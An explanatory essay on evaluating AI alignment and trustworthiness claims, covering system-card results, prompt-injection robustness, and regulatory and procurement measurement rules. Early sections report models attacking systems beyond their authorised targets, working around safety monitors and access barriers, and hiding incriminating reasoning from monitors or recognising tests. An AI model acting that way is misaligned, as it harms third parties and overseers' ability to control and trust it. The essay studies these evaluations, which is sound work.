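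OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "our most aligned model" in its launch announcement. Part of its evidence was a new test in which the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. The test, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), is based on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent tries to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems and placed a second code, as bait, in infrastructure the agent had no permission to attack. It did this after earlier models misbehaved on similar problems in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol made a substantial attack on the bait in 55.4% of runs, and Astra in none.

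Skill at hacking doesn't explain this result, because Astra solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs and could have gained from the shortcut in nearly all the others. The test is therefore better evidence of safety than a benchmark like TruthfulQA, on which more capable models score higher almost automatically. But it covers only one kind of temptation, and Astra had weaker results on other tests of whether it stays within its limits.

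| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the bait | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tries to get round a safety monitor that has just blocked a command | 5% | 0% |
| Works around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Causes an unintended outcome in a simulated workplace, with default instructions | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The UK AI Security Institute also tested Astra on difficult simulated cybersecurity problems in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs where the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets, for instance by trying to slip malicious code into open-source software. It did so in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it might behave differently in a real one.

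A more capable model may also be better at recognising tests, which would be another way for capability to raise safety scores. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 50.6% of samples at the highest effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

The evidence supports the claim that Astra is "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" on most of what OpenAI measured. The claim that Astra is "our most aligned model" is broader, since it covers every earlier model and every aspect of alignment. But OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor and that Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials. Six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of limitations, adding a warning that a zero attack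 rate doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) makes the same comparison with Sol but lacks the sentence about limitations that now follows it in the card.

### Tests built from older models' mistakes

OpenAI also reports that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than Sol. The test uses conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing errors, and OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. OpenAI's wording fits the measure in that it refers to factual errors and makes no claim about honesty.

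However, this way of choosing questions favours new models. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, but different ones. On a test made up only of the first model's errors, the second would look far more accurate. If some of the flagged conversations were with Sol, this could explain part of Astra's lead. A test with a fixed set of questions, such as AA-Omniscience, would be a useful check.

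OpenAI acknowledges the same problem in its test of resistance to jailbreaks. The test uses prompts designed to defeat OpenAI's earlier models, so OpenAI says those models' lower scores are expected. To partly correct for this, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking program that it hadn't used in Astra's training.

Measured robustness also depends on the number of attempts an attacker gets. In OpenAI's test of indirect prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks. Gray Swan, an outside company, estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed against Astra in 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for Sol. Even at OpenAI's failure rate of 0.21% per attempt, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. Both tests support the claim that Astra is more robust than Sol, but Gray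 Swan's is more useful to a company deciding whether to let Astra read its email.

### A threshold for loss of control

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses safety under two headings, malicious use and loss of control. The rule for loss of control comes from xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which allows the company to deploy a model if its dishonesty rate on MASK is below 1 in 2. The framework also states that xAI's models "do not exhibit high levels of concerning propensities" in real-world settings.

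Honesty under pressure is relevant to loss of control because a model that lied about its actions would be harder to supervise. But MASK's examples are mostly short writing and question-answering tasks, and they don't test whether an agent would resist shutdown, copy itself or exceed its permissions. xAI calls MASK an example of the benchmarks it may use and plans to add other thresholds, but in this version of the framework MASK provides the only numerical limit for loss of control.

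The limit is also lenient. Of the ten models whose lying rates Ren and colleagues list, eight would pass, including GPT-4o. A model could lie in 49% of the examples, evade the question in the rest and still pass. xAI sets a much stricter limit, 1 answer in 20, for restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Passing the threshold shows only that a model lies in fewer than half of MASK's situations, which is very weak support for a claim that its concerning tendencies are low.

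The benchmark has changed since xAI set the limit. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) lists a test called "MASK-Rectified", and the company corrected its MASK result five days after the card's original date. A limit of 1 in 2 may be stricter or more lenient on a revised benchmark than on the original, so xAI would need to set it again.

### Claims that stay within the measure

OpenAI made a more careful claim about GPT-6 Astra in the same system card. It reported that Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as Sol did in a simulation of internal coding work. OpenAI replayed real tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had each model produce the next turn. An automated monitor then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour a reasonable user would strongly object to and probably not expect, such as deleting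 cloud data without permission. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above and Sol received 73, out of 54,218 tasks each.

The claim specifies the test, the kind of task and the comparison, and it refers to flags instead of misbehaviour. That distinction matters because the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the fall in flags could come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed. The size of the fall is also uncertain because of chance. If the flags are independent, the counts are compatible with a true reduction of about 30% to 70%. OpenAI also checked whether Astra did better only because it recognised the simulation. Astra still had about 57% fewer flags on tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned being tested, although a model can recognise a test without writing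 that down.

Anthropic made a similarly limited claim when it announced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two products built on the same underlying model. It wrote that its automated alignment assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, similar to that of the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic attributed the finding to a specific assessment and didn't present greater capability as evidence of safety. In the system card for the models' successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it reported the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released. It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain how such models behave.

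## Standards, law and public purchasing

A developer that calls its model safe usually chooses the tests itself. Laws, standards and contracts could instead set the measure and the threshold, but most of those that deal with trustworthiness only name a property and let the supplier or the buyer decide how to measure it and what result is good enough.

### International standards and the EU AI Act

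In 2022, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TS 5723, a vocabulary of trustworthiness. They define trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. Like Jacovi and colleagues' idea of a contract, this definition has no definite content until someone states the expectations. The vocabulary lists characteristics such as accuracy, reliability, robustness and transparency, and which of them matter depends on the context. It contains no tests that a system could pass or fail.

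NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023, divides trustworthiness into seven groups of characteristics. A trustworthy system is valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the others, so transparency can't make up for a system that doesn't work. Organisations that follow the framework choose and document their own metrics, and NIST doesn't prescribe how much risk they should tolerate.

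The framework is voluntary, but a buyer can make it binding. A 2026 Department of Energy letter to its contracting officers, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, requires the AI systems they buy to comply with the framework's guidance. The framework has no passing score, so a supplier can show only that it followed the framework's process.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, including those for emergency triage, recruitment and credit scoring, to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. "Consistently" here means that performance shouldn't deteriorate, not that identical runs must give the same answer. The article doesn't mention calibration.

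Suppliers must declare their system's accuracy, and the metric they used, in the instructions for use. A hospital could learn that a triage model is 60% accurate, but the article doesn't specify whether 60% is appropriate. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, suppliers may assess their own compliance, so they make that judgement first. The same article requires the European Commission to encourage work on benchmarks and measurement methods, which suggests that the legislators knew suitable ones were missing.

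Under the Act, these duties were to apply to most of the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to no later than 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, partly because the supporting technical standards were late. The Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write them, and the first deadline passed in April 2025. The drafts include a "trustworthiness framework", part of which deals with accuracy and robustness.

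A draft standard has no legal effect. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system built to it meets the requirement of the Act that it covers. Standards committees, whose members include people from companies that will have to comply, would then make much of the choice that Article 15 leaves open. The dispute over COMPAS showed that choosing a measure can mean choosing between values, and it is odd to give that choice to a technical committee.

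In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) argue that the EU conflates trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. After reviewing research on trust in public institutions and in AI, they conclude that the EU's view of trust is too simple and that the Act may not produce the trust it is meant to create. People could still trust AI systems more or less than the systems deserve.

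Acceptability and trustworthiness can differ. A region with too few doctors might accept a triage model that gets one patient in ten wrong because the alternative is worse, but that would not make the model more accurate. A defender of the Act could reasonably reply that regulators have to draw a line somewhere, and that "good enough to rely on for this purpose" is close to what trustworthiness means. But that standard works only if someone has stated what is good enough, and the word "appropriate" does not specify it.

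### The reasons for refusing credit

American credit law comes closer than any of these texts to requiring explanations to be faithful. Since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, a lender that refuses an application has had to give the principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of this rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must disclose every principal reason, even one whose link to creditworthiness is obscure. The Bureau's example is the age of the applicant's car.

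These duties still apply to complex models. Shanklin and colleagues note that the CFPB confirmed this in circulars it issued in 2022 and 2023 and withdrew in 2025. A 2026 rule also removed a test for discriminatory effects from the same regulation. Neither change affected the duty to give accurate reasons.

The law therefore specifies the property clearly but leaves lenders much more freedom in how to measure it. The CFPB accepts various methods and describes two. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. It can also use any method that gives results substantially similar to either. But the two methods can disagree, as in an invented example where the pass mark is 100 points.

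| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 45 | 65 |
| Use of existing credit | 20 | 35 | 38 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 25 | 27 |
| Total | 75 | 105 | 130 |

The applicant's largest shortfalls relative to people who just passed are in use of credit (15 points) and length of history (10). Relative to everyone, they are in payment history (25) and use of credit (18). The regulator accepts both methods, but a notice that gave two reasons would mention payment history only under the second.

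A scorecard adds up points for each factor, so anyone can see how many points the applicant lost on each one. In a machine learning model, the effect of one factor can depend on another. Nair and colleagues, researchers at Wells Fargo, proposed a method for measuring each factor's effect in such models, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. The method starts from the profile of an approved applicant and switches the factors one at a time to the refused applicant's values. It records how much each switch raises the predicted risk, averages each factor's increase over every possible order of switching, and reports the factors with the largest averages.

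Shanklin and colleagues used their formal framework for faithfulness to ask which of this method's choices the setting can justify. The first choice is which approved applicant to compare with, and they favour one close to the approval line. They do so because a notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, because one of the regulator's two methods makes the same comparison, and because applicants who want to qualify need to know where they fell short of the actual standard. Nair and colleagues' method allows this choice, but their illustration uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor.

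The argument is good but not conclusive, because the regulator's other method compares the applicant with everybody. A bank that chose a stronger profile would be ignoring this argument but not clearly breaking a rule.

The second choice, how to treat factors that act together, stays open. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of credit raise the risk score by 4, but only in combination. Late payments and recent credit enquiries raise it by 3 and 2.5 on their own. (The score is the log-odds of default.)

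| Factor | Share under Nair and colleagues' method | Fall in risk if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent enquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and enquiries, even though correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, the applicant would have no reason to check it. Dividing the joint effect avoids counting the same 4 points twice, but it serves the applicant badly here.

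Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the model adds a 4-point penalty if *either* of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so each factor would score zero and the notice might mention neither, even though together they account for the 4-point penalty. Dividing the effect would give each factor 2 points, but wouldn't show that correcting only one leaves the penalty unchanged.

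Longer notices would sometimes help. If the notice in the first example listed four reasons, it would include every factor and the ranking wouldn't matter. But a real model may have dozens of factors, and the CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant.

The bank chooses the measure, and the law sets no minimum score for faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues cite earlier work warning that such ambiguity lets companies pick explanations that are hard to contest. Requiring a bank to publish its method and comparison profile would at least let an outsider check whether another reasonable choice would have changed the reasons given.

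### "Truth-seeking" models in American purchasing

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on the language models that the federal government buys. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, then issued guidance on how to carry it out in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). This memorandum turned two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", into contract requirements. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

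The order defines a truth-seeking model as one that answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. This definition covers at least two properties, and an agency's choice of product can depend on which one it measures. System G, the invented model that always guessed, gave more right answers than System D, which often declined. An agency that measured truth-seeking by accuracy would buy G, but one that measured it by how rarely a model guesses wrongly instead of declining would buy D.

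Which measure matters most also depends on how a tool is used. Vought gives the example of a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, for which truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality. But a summary should first be checked for source faithfulness, which here means whether it matches the incident reports. A factuality test with general-knowledge questions would be a poor measure of that.

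What the memorandum calls a minimum threshold is a documentation requirement. Agencies must request four things from every vendor: an acceptable use policy; a card describing the model, system or data; materials that help people use the product; and a way for users to report bad outputs. Such cards often include benchmark scores, but the memorandum doesn't specify which benchmarks to use or what score is enough. An agency that wants more assurance may request the vendor's own results on bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy, including how the model handles ambiguous questions compared with straightforward ones. The vendor still chooses the tests, and the agency decides whether the results are satisfactory.

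The Department of Energy letter, dated 8 May 2026, shows how one agency turned this into a contract. The letter copies the full definition of truth-seeking into its list of terms. The attached clause, the part that binds the contractor, defines it differently, as a system "oriented toward generating factual, grounded, and accurate outputs with documented limitations". This replaces acknowledging uncertainty with documenting limitations. A model that answered every question with total assurance could arguably comply if its manual listed the subjects on which it was unreliable.

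The contractor also promises to have used reasonably designed processes to promote factual outputs, including evaluation on "appropriate benchmarks". The clause doesn't specify how often the model must be right. The letter tells contracting officers to put minimum accuracy and performance thresholds in their requests for bids, but gives no figures or metric, so each office has to choose its own. For tests of bias, the clause refers to "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", which leaves it unclear who writes the tests.

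The penalties are much more definite. If a contractor fails to correct a violation, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure for future bids or end the contract. Contractors must verify every year that the system still complies and give advance notice of changes likely to affect its factuality, neutrality or safety. These duties are useful, but a contractor can hardly know whether it risks losing payment if nobody has told it how accurate the system must be.

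The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of many federal agencies, took longer to settle its wording. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a law firm alert, compares the first two drafts. Under the March draft, a contractor that broke the principles could have to pay for removing its system, with no chance to correct the problem first, and the government did not have to disclose the basis of its finding. The June draft still required a model to be "truthful" and to acknowledge uncertainty, but it gave the contractor written notice, a chance to fix the fault, and enough information to understand what had gone wrong.

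GSA issued the clause itself at the end of September. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model that prioritises accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and that acknowledges uncertainty. The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", and may suspend use of the model at any time.

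A contractor can meet its duty to make reasonable efforts and still supply a model that does badly on the government's truthfulness test, whatever that turns out to be. Will also reports that contractors must tell the government within seven days about a material change that degrades the truthfulness of outputs. Whether a change degrades truthfulness can depend on the measure. When System D learned the answers to questions it used to decline, its accuracy and its hallucination rate both rose. A contractor that measured accuracy would report an improvement, while one that measured hallucination rate would have to disclose the same change as a deterioration.

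### What the purchasing rules have changed so far

Most of the documented effects are changes to contract terms. The memorandum led the Department of Energy to write a clause and attach it to new contracts. GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer and changed the text of its own clause. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that some of the changes were ones industry groups had requested. GSA's clause took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that GSA planned to add it to its main schedule of contracts in November and that formal rulemaking will follow. The clause has been in effect for only a few weeks, which is too short a time to show whether agencies are buying more truthful models.

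The harms attributed to these duties are also mostly predictions. In August, Will (2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*) reported that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of the June draft, including the "unbiased AI principles". In October, Will (2026, *'Hallelujah'*) found that some of the earlier critics were relieved by the new text but still worried about how it would work in practice. Companies that sell to the government have an interest in weaker duties, so their objections are not evidence that the duties would do damage, though they may still be right that the wording is vague.

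Because the texts let a contractor choose its own "appropriate benchmarks", it could choose the ones on which its model looks best, or ones on which all good models score about the same. The second kind is common. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks were so saturated that they barely separated the leading models. Showing that contractors actually exploit this freedom would require comparing what they submit with their results on tests that the buyer chose.

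European public buyers can choose to use model contract clauses, which a group supported by the Commission updated in March 2025. There is a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The full version follows Article 15 in requiring an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and the buyer and supplier write the level and the metric into an annex. This is better than leaving both unstated, because a blank space in an annex is hard to overlook, but it helps only buyers who know which level and metric to specify.

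### Two tenders, two winners

A hypothetical city invites bids for a system to answer residents' questions about benefits and promises to choose the most trustworthy one. The bidders are the invented Systems A and B. A is always 60% confident and gets the same 60 of 100 questions right on every run, while B is always 99% confident and gets 90% right.

The official who drafts the scoring rules might reasonably give half the points for calibration and half for consistency, so that each bidder gets 50 × (1 − expected calibration error) + 50 × consistency. A colleague might prefer the Brier score, which is also a reasonable measure of the quality of a system's confidence, and give each bidder 100 × (1 − Brier score).

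| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Points for ECE (of 50) | 50 | 45.5 |
| Points for consistency (of 50) | 50 | 32 |
| Total in the first tender | 100 | 77.5 |
| Total in the second tender (Brier score) | 76 | 90.2 |

System A easily wins the first tender, and system B wins the second. Each official could truthfully tell the city council that they had bought the more trustworthy system, according to a recognised measure.

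B's developer could try to raise B's score under the first set of rules by submitting the majority answer from five runs. If B's errors were independent, its accuracy would rise to about 99%, its ECE would fall to near 0 and its consistency would rise to about 0.97. B would then score about 98 points and still lose to a system that gets 40% of residents' questions wrong.

Adding a minimum accuracy of 85% would exclude A and fix this tender. But two bidders that both passed could still rank in different orders on ECE and the Brier score. The official therefore has to decide what residents or staff will do with the stated confidence. If staff will check every answer below a certain confidence, the system needs to give lower confidence to its wrong answers, and neither A nor B does that. A tender that scored bidders on AUROC would give both 0.5 and might lead the city to look for a third bidder.

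### How many questions a comparison needs

Choosing the right measure isn't enough if the test is too small. Take two bidders that answer 200 questions each, from separate random samples. One gets 176 right (88%) and the other 184 (92%). The standard error of the difference is

√(0.88 × 0.12 / 200 + 0.92 × 0.08 / 200) = 0.030,

or 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the four-point difference runs from about −2 to +10 points, so the bidder with the lower score may well be the better one.

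If the bidders' true accuracies are 88% and 92%, the weaker bidder will tie or win about one time in ten on a test of this size, and the difference in scores will be statistically significant only about a quarter of the time. To get a significant difference 80% of the time, the buyer would need around 880 questions for each bidder.

Giving both bidders the same questions can help, because the comparison then depends only on the questions that one bidder gets right and the other gets wrong. If the bidders get 176 and 184 questions right, the difference is significant at the 5% level only when the weaker bidder correctly answers at most two questions that the stronger one gets wrong. The buyer therefore needs each bidder's result on every question, but a vendor's model card usually gives only totals.

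Pass marks have the same problem. If the pass mark is 90% on 200 questions, a bidder whose true accuracy is 88% would pass more than one time in five, and one whose true accuracy is 92% would fail about one time in eight. Calibration is even harder to measure on so few answers. By Chatterjee and Barber's formula, a perfectly calibrated system with confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1 would typically show a gap of about 9 percentage points between confidence and accuracy in ten bins, which is as large as B's real gap.

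### What a requirement needs to state

There are good reasons to keep laws and standards general. Article 15 has to cover triage models, recruitment software and much else, and no single accuracy figure could suit them all. A number in a law can also become obsolete, or apply to a test that has since changed, as happened with xAI's limit on MASK. A fixed number gives developers a target to train for, and Anthropic's experiments showed how a model can learn to pass a test without behaving better elsewhere. The credit rule has lasted since the days of paper scorecards partly because the regulator required accurate reasons but no particular method for finding them.

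These reasons for leaving the numbers out of a statute are much weaker for a contract. A contract covers one system and one use, the parties can revise it, and the buyer can keep the test questions secret. The Department of Energy seems to accept this in its letter, where it tells officers to set thresholds for each purchase but gives no example of a good threshold.

The hospital that wants a triage model might write such a requirement as follows. The figures are invented, and the hospital's doctors would have to choose the real ones.

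| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Property | The model doesn't rank patients as less urgent than a senior doctor would |
| Measure | Share of patients whom it places at least one level too low |
| Test data | 2,000 intake notes, drawn at random from last winter, labelled by senior doctors and never shown to the supplier |
| Threshold | 2% |
| Uncertainty | The upper end of the 95% confidence interval must be below the threshold |
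| Retesting | Every three months, and before any change to the model goes live |

Under the uncertainty rule, a model can make at most 27 errors in 2,000 notes (1.35%) and still meet the 2% threshold. A model with a true error rate of 2% would rarely pass, and one with a true rate of 1% would pass about 95% of the time. Without the rule, the limit would be 40 errors, and a model with a true rate of exactly 2% would pass about half the time.

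The hospital also needs a second requirement that limits how many patients the model places too high, because a model that sent every patient straight to a doctor would never place one too low. If doctors will use the model's confidence to decide which cases to check, the hospital needs a third requirement for that confidence, with its own measure.

A model that has a 95% chance of passing each test will still fail at least one of four quarterly tests about one time in five, just by bad luck. The contract should therefore require a second, larger test before the hospital withholds payment. Each test needs new notes, because a supplier that had seen the old ones could train its model on them.
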